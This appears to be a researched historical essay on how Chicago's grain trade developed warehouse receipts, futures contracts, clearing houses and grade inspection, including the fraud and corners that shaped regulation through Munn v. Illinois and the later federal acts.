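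Nelson also held that an operator could not deny having the grain when someone had bought the receipt in good faith. This made receipts safer to buy, because buyers did not have to investigate how each one was issued. But it also meant that the original depositors might have to share their wheat with innocent buyers of false receipts.

### The register of 1870

A holder could not tell from his own receipt how many others were outstanding. Since 1857, the Board of Trade had wanted to record grain shipments and validate their sale, but the elevator owners resisted. Article 13 of the Illinois constitution of 1870 required every elevator in a city of at least 100,000 people, which meant Chicago, to state under oath each week how much grain of each grade it held and which receipts were outstanding. The operator had to post one copy of the statement in his office, update it daily, and file another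 for public inspection. Anyone who held a receipt could also examine the grain and the warehouse's books.

The rule let people compare an elevator's reported grain with its reported receipts. If an elevator reported 500,000 bushels of No. 2 spring wheat and receipts for 510,000, then 10,000 bushels were missing. An operator who wanted to hide false receipts had to leave them off the list or overstate the grain in his bins. A buyer could catch an omission by looking for his receipt on the list, but catching an overstatement required someone to measure the grain.

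Munn & Scott, which ran four Chicago elevators with room for 2.7 million bushels, used the second trick. Ira Munn had been president of the Board of Trade in 1860. The firm ignored the new state law and kept the official registrar out of its buildings. In 1872 it agreed to admit the Board's inspectors but asked them to visit its elevators last. Before they came, it built floors across the tops of several bins and spread grain over them so that the bins looked full. According to American Heritage, this fooled the inspectors until an employee revealed it. The firm had no grain to back receipts for 300,000 bushels.

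The firm was already close to ruin after a failed attempt to corner the wheat market. To prevent a panic, George Armour & Co. bought Munn's interests and quietly bought enough grain to honour the receipts. The $10,000 bond that the state's 1871 statute required from each operator would have covered little of the loss, since the missing wheat was worth $300,000 at a dollar a bushel.

The courts disagreed about whether an operator should keep his own grain in the shared bins. Adams had seen no harm in it, since the owner of an elevator could be a joint owner like anyone else, provided he took out no more than he had put in. Graham had put in his own grain and then taken out far more. The Illinois Supreme Court was stricter in the 1902 case, holding that an operator who traded in grain had interests opposed to those of the people whose grain he was guarding. With two judges dissenting, it struck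 down an 1897 law that had allowed the practice under extra supervision by inspectors.

### From paper to electronic receipts

Receipts moved between states, but each state's laws applied only within its borders. In 1906 a national conference of state law commissioners proposed the Uniform Warehouse Receipts Act, which set out what a receipt must contain and made it a crime to issue one for goods the warehouse had not received. A warehouse that issued a second negotiable receipt for the same goods had to mark it "duplicate". States adopted the act over the following decades and later replaced it with a chapter of the Uniform Commercial Code, the model law that now governs most American trade.

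The United States Warehouse Act of 1916 created a voluntary federal licence for warehouses, which brought bonding and federal inspection. A licensed warehouse's receipts were easier to borrow against. Receipts also continued to be registered. *Speculation and the Chicago Board of Trade* (Boyle, 1920) describes traders delivering grain with a receipt "properly registered and indorsed" from an approved warehouse.

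Congress allowed electronic receipts for cotton in the early 1990s and for other farm products in 2000. An approved company keeps a central record that names one holder for each receipt, and changes the name when the receipt is sold. This makes it much harder to sell or pledge the same receipt twice, but a warehouse can still enter a receipt for grain it never had.

### Existence, quality and title

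A receipt certifies that the goods exist, that they are of the stated quality, and that the holder has title to them, a right of ownership that no one else can defeat. Any one of these can be false while the other two are true, so each needs its own check.

Someone independent of the warehouse has to measure the goods to confirm that they exist. Buyers still lose large sums when no one does. In 2023 the commodity trader Trafigura took a $577 million charge over missing nickel, according to a news report reposted on a traders' forum as *Nickel Fraud*. The company believed it was the victim of a systematic fraud.

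Judging grain quality takes an expert, and the quality can change in storage. In 1861 "wheat doctors" at Chicago's elevators disguised a large quantity of spoiled grain and mixed it with good grain. The 1871 statute therefore required inspectors to grade grain when it left an elevator as well as when it arrived.

Inspecting goods does not show who owns them. In 2014 Chinese authorities began investigating whether a metals trader at the port of Qingdao had used duplicate receipts to pledge the same aluminium and copper to several lenders. Standard Chartered put its exposure there at about $250 million, and Citigroup disclosed about $285 million in financing on metal at Qingdao and a second port. If metal was pledged in this way, a bank's inspector might still have found the right quantity and grade. To discover the other loans, the bank would have needed access to the other lenders' records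 or to a register they all used.

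## How did futures contracts grow out of grades and receipts, and what did they achieve?

Warehouse receipts let people trade wheat already in a Chicago elevator. But much of the wheat they wanted to trade was still on a farm or a train, and its price could change before it arrived. Merchants protected themselves by agreeing on a price in advance, and over about twenty years they turned these private agreements into futures contracts.

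### Prices that outran samples

The telegraph reached Chicago in 1848. The first messages from New York went through Detroit and took about eighteen hours, but later ones took seconds. Cronon retells a newspaper story from that September about a man who learned at the telegraph office that eastern wheat prices were rising. He hurried to the docks and bought a cargo at 80 cents a bushel from a seller who had not heard the news. Within fifteen minutes the price was 85 cents, and he had made $500.

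Grain samples travelled more slowly than telegraphed prices, so by the time a sample reached New York, the price that had attracted the buyer might be gone. Once he trusted Chicago's grades, he could read the day's price for No. 2 spring wheat and telegraph an order for 5,000 bushels without seeing any of it. The Board of Trade began regularly posting telegrams from New York in 1858, and its new hall of 1860 had a telegraph office at one end of the trading room.

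Such orders greatly increased the use of to-arrive contracts, in which a seller promised delivery at an agreed price within a set period, such as thirty days. The seller no longer had to fear a fall in price during transit and could borrow from a bank against the contract. Cronon remarks that one of these contracts would have saved John Burrows from the price collapse he faced when he took his potatoes to New Orleans.

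The contracts also suited speculators. Someone who expected the price of wheat to fall could sell short, promising wheat he did not own. If he sold 10,000 bushels at 70 cents a bushel for delivery in June, and the price then fell to 65 cents, he could buy receipts at the lower price, hand them over and keep $500. This was possible because any wheat graded No. 2 spring would satisfy the buyer, and the seller could obtain it in minutes by buying receipts.

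To-arrive contracts were hard to resell because each had its own terms and depended on the person who had signed it. Santos explains in Financial History (2018) that finding a counterparty was easier than finding him again after he had lost money on the contract.

### What the Board fixed in 1865

In March 1863 the Board adopted rules for settling forward contracts between its members. Santos dates the first futures to May 1865, when the Board standardised the forward contracts already in common use. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, dates formal rules on deposits and delivery to October of that year. Under the new system, traders had only a few things left to decide.

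| Term | Who decided it |
|---|---|
| Size of one contract | The Board (5,000 bushels was standard by 1868) |
| What counted as each grade | The Board |
| Delivery date | The Board, usually the last day of certain months |
| Delivery and settlement procedures | The Board |
| Who could trade, and when | The Board (members only, at set times) |
| Deposits as security | The traders, under the Board's rules |
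| Price | The traders |
| Number of contracts | The traders |

Traders chose among the grades and months on offer. Two contracts for No. 2 spring wheat for June delivery therefore differed only in price, so a trader who had bought one could offset it by selling another.

### Was Chicago first?

The CFTC's annual reports once dated Chicago futures to 1859, the year of the Board's charter. Later Board documents give 1877, when it began publishing futures prices regularly. Cronon thinks nobody can give an exact date, because speculators were already trading to-arrive contracts heavily during the Crimean War.

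The economist Jeffrey Williams argues that Buffalo had a futures market well before Chicago. *Origins of the Modern Exchange Clearinghouse* (Moser 1994) reports his evidence that by 1847 forward sales of flour there often outnumbered sales for immediate delivery. Traders took deposits as security and mostly settled by paying price differences. When ice on the Great Lakes blocked deliveries due in May one spring, all but one of the firms that had promised flour and grain settled without a lawsuit or delay.

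Buffalo's traders did this without numbered grades. Their contracts named the place the grain or flour came from, so everyone knew roughly what quality to expect. Moser calls these contracts futures because he defines a future by its purpose, as an enforceable substitute for a cash trade. They are not futures under the stricter definition, in which an exchange fixes the terms, because the traders themselves kept their contracts comparable.

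Some markets abroad may have traded futures before Chicago did. Iorgulescu, Pütz and Siklos (2022), in *“Evil” Speculators?*, list the rice futures of the Dojima exchange in eighteenth-century Osaka and the Baltic grain trade of Amsterdam in the late sixteenth century, but say neither became as dominant as Chicago. Jacks, in *Populists v. Theorists*, doubts that either is comparable to a modern futures market. He describes the Dutch trade as informal and sporadic, and the circumstances of the Japanese one as tenuous and sometimes "outright bizarre". If Dojima does count, a futures market does not need railroads, steam elevators or a telegraph, although these explain why Chicago developed one when it did.

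### A merchant with 5,000 bushels

Suppose a merchant buys 5,000 bushels of No. 2 spring wheat in October at $1.00 a bushel, planning to sell it to a miller in March. On the same day he hedges by selling one May futures contract at $1.06. The extra six cents is roughly what it costs to keep wheat until May. In March wheat has fallen to 80 cents. He sells his wheat and buys back the futures contract, and his result depends on how far the futures price has fallen. (All these prices are invented.)

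| | May futures at 82 cents | May futures at 90 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | Loses 20 cents a bushel, or $1,000 | Loses 20 cents a bushel, or $1,000 |
| Futures | Gains 24 cents a bushel, or $1,200 | Gains 16 cents a bushel, or $800 |
| Result before storage costs | $200 gain | $200 loss |

He would have lost $1,000 in either case without the hedge. The hedge leaves him exposed only to changes in the gap between the futures price and the cash price, which traders call the basis. The basis was six cents when he started. If it shrinks to two cents he gains four cents a bushel, and if it widens to ten he loses four. The basis usually moves much less than the price of wheat, but a hedger still bears the risk that it moves against him.

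The possibility of delivery keeps the futures price from moving far from the price of wheat. If May futures stood well above the price of wheat late in May, traders could buy wheat, sell futures and deliver the receipts at a profit, which would push the two prices together. But they can do this only with wheat of the right grade in a Chicago elevator. A merchant whose wheat is in Iowa, or is of another grade, might see its price drop while the futures price stays up.

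### Two speculators and a price difference

Cronon gives an example of a futures contract settled without any wheat changing hands. Jones sells Smith a contract for 10,000 bushels at 70 cents a bushel, due at the end of June. On the last day, the price of wheat is 68 cents. Jones could buy the wheat for $6,800 and deliver it to Smith for $7,000, but it is easier for Smith to pay him the $200 difference. If the price had risen to 72 cents, Jones would have paid Smith $200.

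Chicago's contracts always called for delivery of grain, unlike some modern futures, which specify cash settlement, in which the loser pays the difference from a reference price. A buyer who insisted on grain could take the seller to court, but few insisted. According to the Board's figures from the 1870s, traders closed more than 90 per cent of contracts by offsetting them, which meant taking an equal and opposite contract instead of delivering.

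Trade in futures contracts soon far exceeded trade in grain itself. In 1875 the *Chicago Tribune* estimated the city's cash grain business at about $200 million a year and its futures business at $2 billion. According to a later estimate repeated in *Financial History*, American exchanges traded an average of 24 billion bushels of grain futures a year between 1884 and 1889, about eight times the amount farmers marketed.

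Trading volume counted a contract every time it was traded, which inflated these multiples that critics found scandalous. The merchant in the earlier example hedged 5,000 bushels but added 10,000 to the volume, because he sold futures and later bought them back. Speculators who traded one contract among themselves ten times in a day added 50,000. Futures remained tied to real wheat because the holder of any contract could still demand delivery when it came due.

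### The corner of June 1868

In late May and early June 1868 a syndicate led by two grain traders, John Lyon of Chicago and Angus Smith of Milwaukee, quietly bought futures for nearly a million bushels of No. 2 spring wheat, due on 30 June. It also gained control of most of the wheat available for delivery. Most of the sellers had promised wheat they did not own, at $1.80 to $1.90 a bushel. When the contracts came due, they had to buy it from the syndicate.

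On 30 June the price of wheat in Chicago reached $2.20. A speculator who had sold one 5,000-bushel contract at $1.90 and had to buy wheat at $2.20 lost $1,500. The same wheat sold for $2.00 in New York, and shipping it there cost at least 40 cents a bushel, so it would normally have sold for no more than about $1.60 in Chicago. By Cronon's figures, the syndicate made an average of 25 cents a bushel on 875,000 bushels, or nearly $220,000. It still had to sell the wheat it had bought, and five minutes after the contracts expired nobody would buy any at $1.85.

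The market took weeks to recover. Most traders stopped trading because they feared another corner in July and the dumping of the syndicate's wheat. Sales fell to about a tenth of their usual level. Although Chicago's elevators held plenty of wheat, some sellers who had promised wheat for July brought it south from Racine, Wisconsin, at nearly the cost of shipping it from Chicago to Buffalo. Millers bought their wheat in other cities.

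In the last week of June, No. 2 wheat sold for more than No. 1, the better grade. The contracts called for No. 2, so desperate sellers bought No. 1 and had it graded down. Cronon uses this to argue that grade boundaries made corners possible. The rules treated all wheat within a grade as equal but excluded wheat of every other grade, so the syndicate had to control only one grade of one grain. Buying up everything in the city's elevators, which had room for 11.6 million bushels in 1870, would have been far harder.

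Hedgers could lose money too. A merchant who had sold June futures to hedge wheat still in Iowa would have lost money on the futures when their price jumped, while his wheat stayed near its usual price, unless he could get it to Chicago in time.

Another corner that September, this time in corn, embarrassed even the Board's president, and in October members passed a resolution calling corners "essentially improper and fraudulent". A panel could now declare that a corner existed and let the trapped sellers deliver other grades. This addressed the cause of corners by enlarging the supply of grain that sellers could deliver. But the directors were reluctant to use the remedy, and corners continued past the end of the century. Cronon thinks the Board could hardly do more, because it could not abolish the boundaries between grades without abolishing the futures that relied on them.

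### Did futures steady prices?

Jacks recounts that in the 1890s a national farmers' association condemned futures for lowering the price of wheat, and three weeks later 500 millers condemned them for raising it. A more testable complaint was that speculation made prices more volatile.

Economists had reason to expect futures trading to narrow the seasonal swing in grain prices. Grain is cheap after the harvest, when everyone is selling, and more expensive by spring. A merchant who can hedge by fixing a spring price in advance is more willing to buy grain in autumn and store it. His buying raises the autumn price, and the grain he stores lowers the spring price.

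The cash price of American grain became steadier around the 1870s. Santos (2002) confirms this in *Did Futures Markets Stabilise US Grain Prices?* and gives futures most of the credit, after considering two explanations that involve the Civil War. But transport and communication were also worse before futures arrived, so their effects are hard to separate from those of futures in any before-and-after comparison.

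Jacks first compares prices before and after futures trading began for sixteen commodities between 1865 and 1985. He measures the overall spread of prices, the average change from one month to the next, and the seasonal pattern. Seasonal swings shrank in all sixteen. This comparison has the same weakness as the others, so to try to avoid it he then looks at two cases in which a government banned futures.

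Congress banned onion futures in 1958, after regulators accused traders of manipulating the market. After the ban, onion prices moved more from month to month and their seasonal swings grew, although the evidence that their overall spread increased was weak. The years before the ban included a manipulation in which the March 1956 futures price fell from nearly $2.00 a bag to 15 cents, so if anything the comparison was biased against futures. An earlier US Department of Agriculture study found that the ban had no effect on prices.

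The second case is more persuasive. Germany banned grain futures at the start of 1897, and Berlin's futures market reopened in April 1900. Jacks finds that daily wheat prices in Berlin were more volatile during the ban than before or after it. Prices in Liverpool and New York became steadier while Berlin's futures market was closed and less steady once it reopened, so a general improvement in transport cannot explain the pattern. However, the German law also stopped the exchange from publishing prices, and some of the volatility may have come from traders having less information.

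Later studies examined whether speculators make an existing futures market more volatile. Iorgulescu and colleagues collected daily records of wheat and corn futures in Chicago from 1921 to 1939, including the positions of different classes of trader. They found that speculators responded to past price movements, but found no evidence that their trading increased volatility. Chari and Christiano (2019), in *Financialization in Commodity Markets*, compared goods that have futures with goods that do not, and their data did not support the view that more futures trading makes cash prices more volatile. However, according to an article in the agricultural economics magazine Choices, some theory and some evidence still support the popular suspicion that speculation makes prices more volatile. On balance, the historical studies suggest that futures reduced price swings, most clearly seasonal ones,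 but of these cases only the Berlin ban comes close to an experiment.

### Making the other trader interchangeable

Grades had made bushels of the same grade interchangeable, but traders still risked the other party failing to honour the contract. The Board's first protection against this was margin, a deposit that either trader could demand from the other. It was usually limited to 10 per cent of the contract's value, or $500 on 5,000 bushels at $1.00, and the trader who demanded it had to deposit the same amount. If the price then fell by eight cents, the buyer had to add $400 to cover his loss so far. A trader who missed a deposit was in default, so the other could close the contract before the losses grew.

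Offsetting a contract was simple when both contracts were between the same two traders, who could cancel them and pay the difference. It was harder when a third trader was involved. In an example adapted from Moser, Clark buys 5,000 bushels of wheat from Davis at 93 cents a bushel and sells 5,000 to Brown at 97. Clark has made $200, but he may still have to keep deposits on both contracts, and if Davis fails to deliver, he must find the wheat for Brown.

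Traders solved this by "ringing". Brown, Clark and Davis agree to settle at the current price of 93 cents. Brown pays Clark four cents a bushel, or $200, and takes over Clark's purchase from Davis at 93 cents. Brown's total cost is still 97 cents, and Clark gets his deposits back and leaves the deal. But Brown now depends on Davis, whom he did not choose. Traders could choose whether to join a ring, but could not back out afterwards. In *Oldershaw v. Knoles* (1879), an Illinois court held a customer to such a substitution even though the new trader later failed.

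In 1883 the Board opened a clearing house through which members paid each other the price differences they owed on their contracts. It handled 26,986 cheques in its first fourteen weeks, and a newspaper estimated that the old system would have needed 260,000. The clearing house did not guarantee the payments. When a trader named George Phillips went bankrupt in 1902, 748 members, more than 42 per cent of the total, lost money. Members could check a trader's reputation, but not how much he stood to lose on his contracts with everyone else.

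A complete clearing house removes this problem by becoming the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer. Davis then sells to the clearing house and Brown buys from it, so Brown no longer has to care who Davis is. Clark does both and drops out automatically. The clearing house collects deposits from everyone and settles gains and losses each day. If a trader fails, the clearing house's members bear the loss.

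Minneapolis adopted this system in 1891, and Kansas City followed in 1899. Chicago's members rejected four proposals to change their clearing system between 1911 and 1922, the last by 423 votes to 418. They approved a complete clearing house in September 1925, by 601 votes to 281. It opened in January 1926, sixty years after the first formal rules for futures. According to Moser, the delay was mainly because members feared that the law would treat a clearing house's trades as gambling and did not want to reveal their positions.

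### Gambling, or serious business?

State laws against gambling prohibited trades made with no intention to deliver. These laws threatened an exchange whose members settled nine contracts in ten without delivery, and were a greater threat to a clearing house that would never own any grain. In 1892 both houses of Congress passed bills to tax grain and cotton futures heavily, but the bills narrowly failed to become law because the houses did not reconcile their versions.

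Bucket shops made the Board look worse. These were betting offices where customers gambled on the Board's prices without any order reaching the exchange. Financial History notes that they took respectable names, such as the Christie Grain and Stock Company, and that casual observers could not tell them from exchanges. The Board went to court to stop them from getting its prices, which raised the question of whether its own trading was any different from theirs.

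The Supreme Court decided for the Board in *Board of Trade v. Christie* in 1905, with three justices dissenting. Oliver Wendell Holmes considered a member who had agreed to buy wheat from one trader and to sell the same amount to another at the same time. If everyone exchanged warehouse receipts, they would end up where they started, so "set-off has all the effects of delivery". Traders could therefore expect to settle by paying the difference in price and still mean what their contracts said. The bucket shops had largely disappeared by 1915, and the decision also removed most of the objection to a complete clearing house on the grounds of gambling.

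Federal regulation followed a collapse in farm prices after the First World War. In 1921 Congress taxed grain futures traded outside licensed exchanges at 20 cents a bushel. The Supreme Court struck this down in *Hill v. Wallace* in May 1922, because Congress had used its taxing power to regulate. Congress passed the Grain Futures Act that September, relying instead on its power over trade between the states, and the Court upheld it in 1923.

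The 1922 act banned grain futures trading outside licensed exchanges. To get a licence, an exchange had to keep records of its trades, admit farmers' cooperatives, and act to prevent corners, manipulation and false reports. The 1921 law had required a licensed exchange to be in a city with a substantial cash market in grain and a recognised inspection service, and the new act kept similar requirements. The exchanges still wrote most of the trading rules themselves.

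From June 1923 clearing members had to report large positions to the government every day. Moser argues that this weakened the second objection to a complete clearing house, since members now had to disclose their trades to someone and could choose a body they controlled. In his account, regulators did not impose complete clearing. Iorgulescu and colleagues instead describe it as a response to critical government reports, made when the Board risked losing its licence. The members had come within five votes of approving it before the Grain Futures Act, which supports Moser. But in July 1925 the directors were still refusing to hold another vote, and gave way that summer while the Secretary of Agriculture was pressing for reform.

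## When could traders police quality themselves, and when did they need the state?

Each grade of wheat covered a range of quality, and elevator operators made money from that range by mixing better wheat with worse. The Board of Trade spent much of the 1860s trying to restrain them. It failed, and the state of Illinois took over inspection. In other ports at about the same time, traders controlled quality with little help from any government.

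### Mixing

No. 2 spring wheat had to weigh between 56 and 59 pounds a bushel. Suppose it sells for $1.00 a bushel and Rejected wheat for 90 cents. In an example from Cronon, one farmer sells an elevator 1,000 bushels of No. 2 weighing 59 pounds a bushel, and another sells it 1,000 bushels of Rejected weighing 55. The operator pays $1,000 for the first lot and $900 for the second, then mixes the two lots in one bin. The wheat now averages 57 pounds a bushel, so he has 2,000 bushels of No. 2 worth $2,000, which is $100 more than he paid, and he hasn't cleaned or dried any of it.

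He could have mixed in more of the Rejected wheat, because 57 pounds is still a pound above the minimum. The same 1,000 bushels of heavy wheat would have brought nearly 3,000 bushels of the Rejected up to grade, for a gain of almost $300.

Farmers believed the operator had stolen this money from them but found it hard to say how. Both farmers had received the going price for their grade. The profit came from the extra weight of the first farmer's wheat, for which nobody had paid him. Someone who stored such wheat instead of selling it had a clearer grievance, because he put in 59-pound wheat and his receipt entitled him only to wheat that barely met the grade.

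Pirrong argues that mixing also wasted resources. Operators spent labour blending grain solely to capture value that belonged to someone else. Shippers who expected this did their own mixing first, so their grain reached the elevator already near the bottom of its grade. Owners who expected to lose by storing grain in Chicago stored less of it there.

Narrower grades would have left less room for mixing, but every new boundary would have given farmers and inspectors something else to argue about. The Board also couldn't ban mixing outright, because elevators had to mix wheat within a grade to store it in shared bins. The *Chicago Tribune* traced "the whole possibility of fraud" to the right to mix, while Cronon thinks the opportunity was inherent in grading itself.

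### Seventeen elevators and five partnerships

Mixing was open to argument, but other complaints were about plain cheating. Inspectors sometimes graded arriving grain lower than it deserved, and the elevator operator usually gained the difference in value. Farmers said they had sent two carloads of identical grain to Chicago and had one graded No. 1 and the other Rejected. At a difference of ten to fifteen cents a bushel, that would cost a farmer $32 to $49 on a carload of 325 bushels. The Board replied that its critics made vague charges and had never proved an inspector dishonest or incompetent.

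When grain left, the bias was instead towards grading it too high. According to Pirrong, elevator operators and other sellers pressed inspectors to pass No. 2 wheat as No. 1, which cheated eastern buyers who had ordered by grade. These buyers came to distrust the grades and paid less for almost all Chicago wheat, good or bad.

Ships and railcars also kept arriving with less grain than the elevator operators had certified. Some elevators had equipment designed to siphon grain out of a newly loaded vessel or car and back into the warehouse. Grain owners accused the operators of neglecting damp grain, which can grow mould and heat up in storage, while the operators blamed shippers for not drying it. At least once, operators sold receipts for grain they did not have, then announced that the grain in store was heating. The price fell, and they bought the receipts back at the lower price.

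The operators also knew how much grain the city held, almost to the bushel, while everyone else had to guess. They traded on this knowledge, usually in secret, and a local politician called them "gamblers who play with marked cards". Other dealers avoided the market when they could. Pirrong considers whether the operators deserved to keep this information private. They learned the figures by running their warehouses, so making them publish would have discouraged very little of the costly research that can justify secrecy.

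A dishonest elevator would ordinarily have lost business to an honest one. According to American Heritage, Chicago had thirteen elevator firms in 1858. By 1870 it had seventeen large elevators, but five partnerships ran them all, and their ten to fifteen partners had so many financial ties that they acted as a single bloc. The University of Groningen's *Supreme Court Case* instead counts nine firms, but also says they fixed prices together.

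A shipper could not choose another elevator in the city, because each elevator had a contract with one railroad for all the grain that railroad delivered. The railroad received a share of the elevator's profits. The *Prairie Farmer* put the elevators' total income at about $1 million in 1864. A Board committee in 1866 thought their storage rates "quite high enough", though no higher than Buffalo's.

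### Why the Board could not stop them

After the Civil War the Board repeatedly asked the operators to accept better inspection and weighing, a system for registering and cancelling receipts, and regular reports of the grain in store. The two sides reached some agreements, but none lasted. In 1870 the operators refused to take measures against false receipts or to publish detailed figures.

Pirrong argues that honest grading and published stock figures would probably have made the Chicago trade as a whole richer, but the warehouse operators would have lost money. No reform could work in their warehouses without their cooperation, so the Board had to compensate them or threaten them with something worse.

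Suppose reform would be worth $200 a year to each of 1,000 members and would cost the operators $100,000 (invented figures). If every member contributed $120, the operators would come out $20,000 ahead and each member $80 ahead. But a member who kept his $120 would still get honest grading if the others paid. He could also claim that reform was worth little to him, and nobody could prove otherwise. Even if the Board had raised the money, the operators could have taken it and carried on as before.

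Threats against the elevator operators were no more promising. Members lost little by refusing to deal with a trader who broke a contract, since they had hundreds of others to trade with, but boycotting the elevators would have meant giving up most of their income. Any merchant who broke such a boycott would have made unusually high profits, and the operators would gladly have hidden his name. Pirrong, in *Exchanges*, adds that expulsion was the Board's only penalty, and that the operators made more from their abuses than membership was worth to them.

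Cronon gives a more favourable account of the Board's inspection. He accepts that some inspectors were dishonest or incompetent, but argues that the Board had no reason to favour buyers or sellers, because most members were both. Even critics agreed that a fair grading system would be useful. In 1861 the *Prairie Farmer* called such a system an incentive to send clean grain, and said that Chicago could hardly handle its volume without one.

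Cronon mostly describes what the Board wanted, and Pirrong what it could make other people do. Cronon's account fits the years around 1860, when the operators let the Board's inspectors into their buildings, probably because they needed grades to fill their shared bins. But accurate grading would have cost them money, and the broken agreements after the war support Pirrong's account.

A scandal in January 1871 is awkward for both. The Board suspended its chief inspector, R. McChesney, for passing a shipment of No. 3 oats mixed with Rejected barley as No. 2 oats. He had apparently done it at the request of a Board director. An association with no interest in biased grading could still have a director who wanted a favour, and people other than elevator operators also corrupted inspection.

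### From the 1867 act to *Munn v. Illinois*

In 1866 a state senator from the Chicago area, F. A. Eastman, proposed a bill for public inspection of elevators, limits on mixing grain, publication of grain stocks and open competition. The Board's directors preferred a weaker version. The Board's members called a mass meeting, overruled the directors and raised money to send a committee of one hundred to lobby in Springfield, the state capital.

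The operators apparently bribed legislators to remove the provisions that would have hurt them most. A friendly legislator added a clause that declared futures void as gambling contracts, which threatened the Board's own business. Nobody seriously tried to enforce the clause, and the legislature repealed it in 1869.

The Warehouse Act of 1867 had no effect because it depended on civil suits, and nobody in the grain business was willing to sue the operators. Much the same problem ruled out a boycott, since one merchant would have borne the cost and the risk while all the others shared the benefit.

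The Board tried again when Illinois wrote a new constitution in 1870. One of the Board's committees drafted Article 13, on warehouses. A rural delegate objected that it was "a grain gamblers' article, and not a farmers' article", and another replied that he would accept a good thing even if it came from Chicago. The convention adopted the article with few changes.

The article required the weekly reports and the register of receipts, and it forbade operators to mix different grades without permission. It also required railroads to deliver grain to whichever elevator the shipper chose. Its last section, which Justia reproduces with the later Supreme Court decision, instructed the legislature to pass grain inspection laws to protect producers, shippers and receivers.

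In April 1870 the Board stopped inspecting the elevators after a dispute with the operators, though Cronon suspects it may also have been trying to pressure the convention. The McChesney scandal broke just as the legislature was considering the details. In 1871 the legislature went further than the Board had asked and gave inspection to a new Railroad and Warehouse Commission. The Board lost control of the system it had created, although the grades themselves changed little.

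The operators refused to take out the licences the law now required, and Illinois prosecuted them. Voters felt so strongly that they changed the membership of the state supreme court to make sure the law would be upheld. The case then went to the US Supreme Court under the name of Ira Munn, whose elevator firm had collapsed in 1872.

On 1 March 1877, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled by seven votes to two in *Munn v. Illinois* that a state could limit what elevators charged for storing grain in bulk. The court did not have to decide anything about grading. According to Oxford University Press's summary of Chief Justice Waite's opinion, he held that the public could regulate property "clothed with a public interest", meaning property whose use affects the whole community. The decision gave states broad power over private business. Pirrong thinks the warehouse laws were probably beneficial, but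 blames the decision for allowing much wasteful regulation later.

### What state inspection changed

Confidence in Chicago's grades recovered quickly. By 1874, according to Cronon, merchants in New York, Philadelphia, Baltimore, Boston and Montreal accepted them without dispute. But Velkar shows that London's buyers went on challenging American certificates for another two decades, because an inspection in America could not reveal what damp and poor storage would do to grain at sea. The London and Liverpool associations did not agree to treat the certificates as final until 1898. Pirrong's claim that Chicago's grades were accepted "in all major markets" by 1875 is therefore too broad.

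State control did less about the other complaints. Pirrong reviews several studies of the 1871 act and concludes that its limits on prices and mixing probably had little measurable effect. One study found that the maximum storage charge was about what elevators already charged. In 1902 the Illinois Supreme Court was still dealing with operators who traded in grain, and in 1920 Boyle gave the "mixing problem" its own appendix.

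The operators could defeat the Board's attempts at inspection by refusing to cooperate, but the state succeeded because it could prosecute them. Pirrong adds that politicians had something to gain by helping many farmers and merchants against a few warehouse owners. Yet the politicians and voters were the same in 1867, when the operators got the law they wanted. State power was not enough until the rules were in the constitution and officials, rather than merchants, were responsible for enforcing them.

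Federal grading came much later. Velkar describes how the US Department of Agriculture began studying corn after 1909 to find measurable signs of its value. Many American grades still relied on words such as "sound", "sweet" and "plump". In 1914 the department issued six numbered grades of corn, based on moisture, damaged kernels and foreign material. The United States Grain Standards Act of 1916 made federal standards compulsory for grain that merchants sold by grade between states. It also required inspectors to hold federal licences, though many still worked for states or exchanges.

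If any single change restored eastern merchants' trust in Chicago's grades, it was state inspection, using grades that merchants had written. Federal grading came too late to explain that trust, since eastern merchants were accepting the grades some forty years before the federal act. Futures did not end the quarrels over quality either. The Board adopted its rules for futures in 1865, and the worst disputes with the elevators came in the next six years. Futures may even have made matters worse, since they gave operators a larger market in which to use their secret knowledge.

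### Railcars in New York and cotton in New Orleans

New York's grain merchants reformed grading without the state. Until 1874, a railroad that brought a carload of grain for an exporter had to deliver that specific car to the pier where his ship was loading. Finding and moving the right car caused many delays. The New York Produce Exchange and the railroads agreed that an inspector would grade each carload as it entered the city and issue a certificate. The railroad could then give the exporter any carload of the same grade.

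The railroads used their lines more efficiently and the merchants paid less for handling, so neither had to bribe or threaten the other. The railroads also had little chance to profit from mixing grain, because merchants usually bought it by the carload, an inspector examined each car, and moving grain between cars was difficult. Pirrong found no record of conflict over the system, which ran smoothly for decades.

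New York's grain traders regulated quality privately but still needed the state to limit handling charges. In 1888 the state legislature capped the charge for elevating, weighing and discharging grain at five-eighths of a cent a bushel, and the Supreme Court followed *Munn* in upholding the cap, according to Justia's summary.

Cotton merchants in New Orleans were losing cotton to theft. The men who took samples from bales to judge their quality cut out more than they needed and sold the rest. Others tore cotton from the edges of bales or broke the bales open. The president of the New Orleans Cotton Exchange put the losses for 1875 at more than $750,000.

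The New Orleans cotton exchange licensed the samplers, kept all the samples, sold them and divided the proceeds among the merchants who used the service. It also posted guards on the levees and paid for them with a charge on each bale. Licensing, which New York's cotton exchange also adopted, cut theft by samplers by as much as 90 per cent. In New Orleans, insurance premiums on stored cotton fell by half in the year after the exchange formed a harbour police force. The exchange did not need the consent of the thieves and dishonest samplers who lost from these measures.

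### Arbitration, samples and "fair average quality"

Traders could control quality through arbitration as well as fixed grades. In the Liverpool Cotton Association's arbitrations, two experts inspected the disputed cotton and tried to agree on how much to take off the price. If they could not agree, a third decided. Either party could then appeal to a committee of nine. Most of Britain's imported cotton came under contracts that sent disputes to Liverpool's arbitrators instead of the courts.

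Arbitration worked partly because each bale of cotton remained identifiable, whereas wheat was mixed together in Chicago bins. A warehouse therefore could not swap good cotton for bad without anyone noticing.

The corn contracts of London and Liverpool also differed in who bore the risk of damage at sea. Buyers took American wheat "tale quale", meaning at the grade on its certificate even if it had heated or got wet on the voyage. A buyer of Indian wheat could refuse a cargo damaged by seawater, and a buyer of wheat from the River Plate, in South America, could ask the arbitrators to reduce the price.

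Russian grain was sold by sample, which let a miller judge it for himself, but Velkar notes that samples could spoil with handling. Buyers in eighteenth-century England had already complained that dealers showed them only selected samples.

Fixed grades would have worked badly for Argentine and Australian wheat. These countries had hardly any elevators, and wheat travelled from farm to port in bags, exposed to weather and insects. Its quality varied more from one month or year to the next than among cargoes that arrived together. An exporter who promised a fixed grade could have broken his contract despite taking every reasonable care.

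The exchanges therefore sold this wheat as "fair average quality". Their standard was a blend of samples from all the cargoes that arrived from the region, and graders rejected any cargo that was much worse than the blend.

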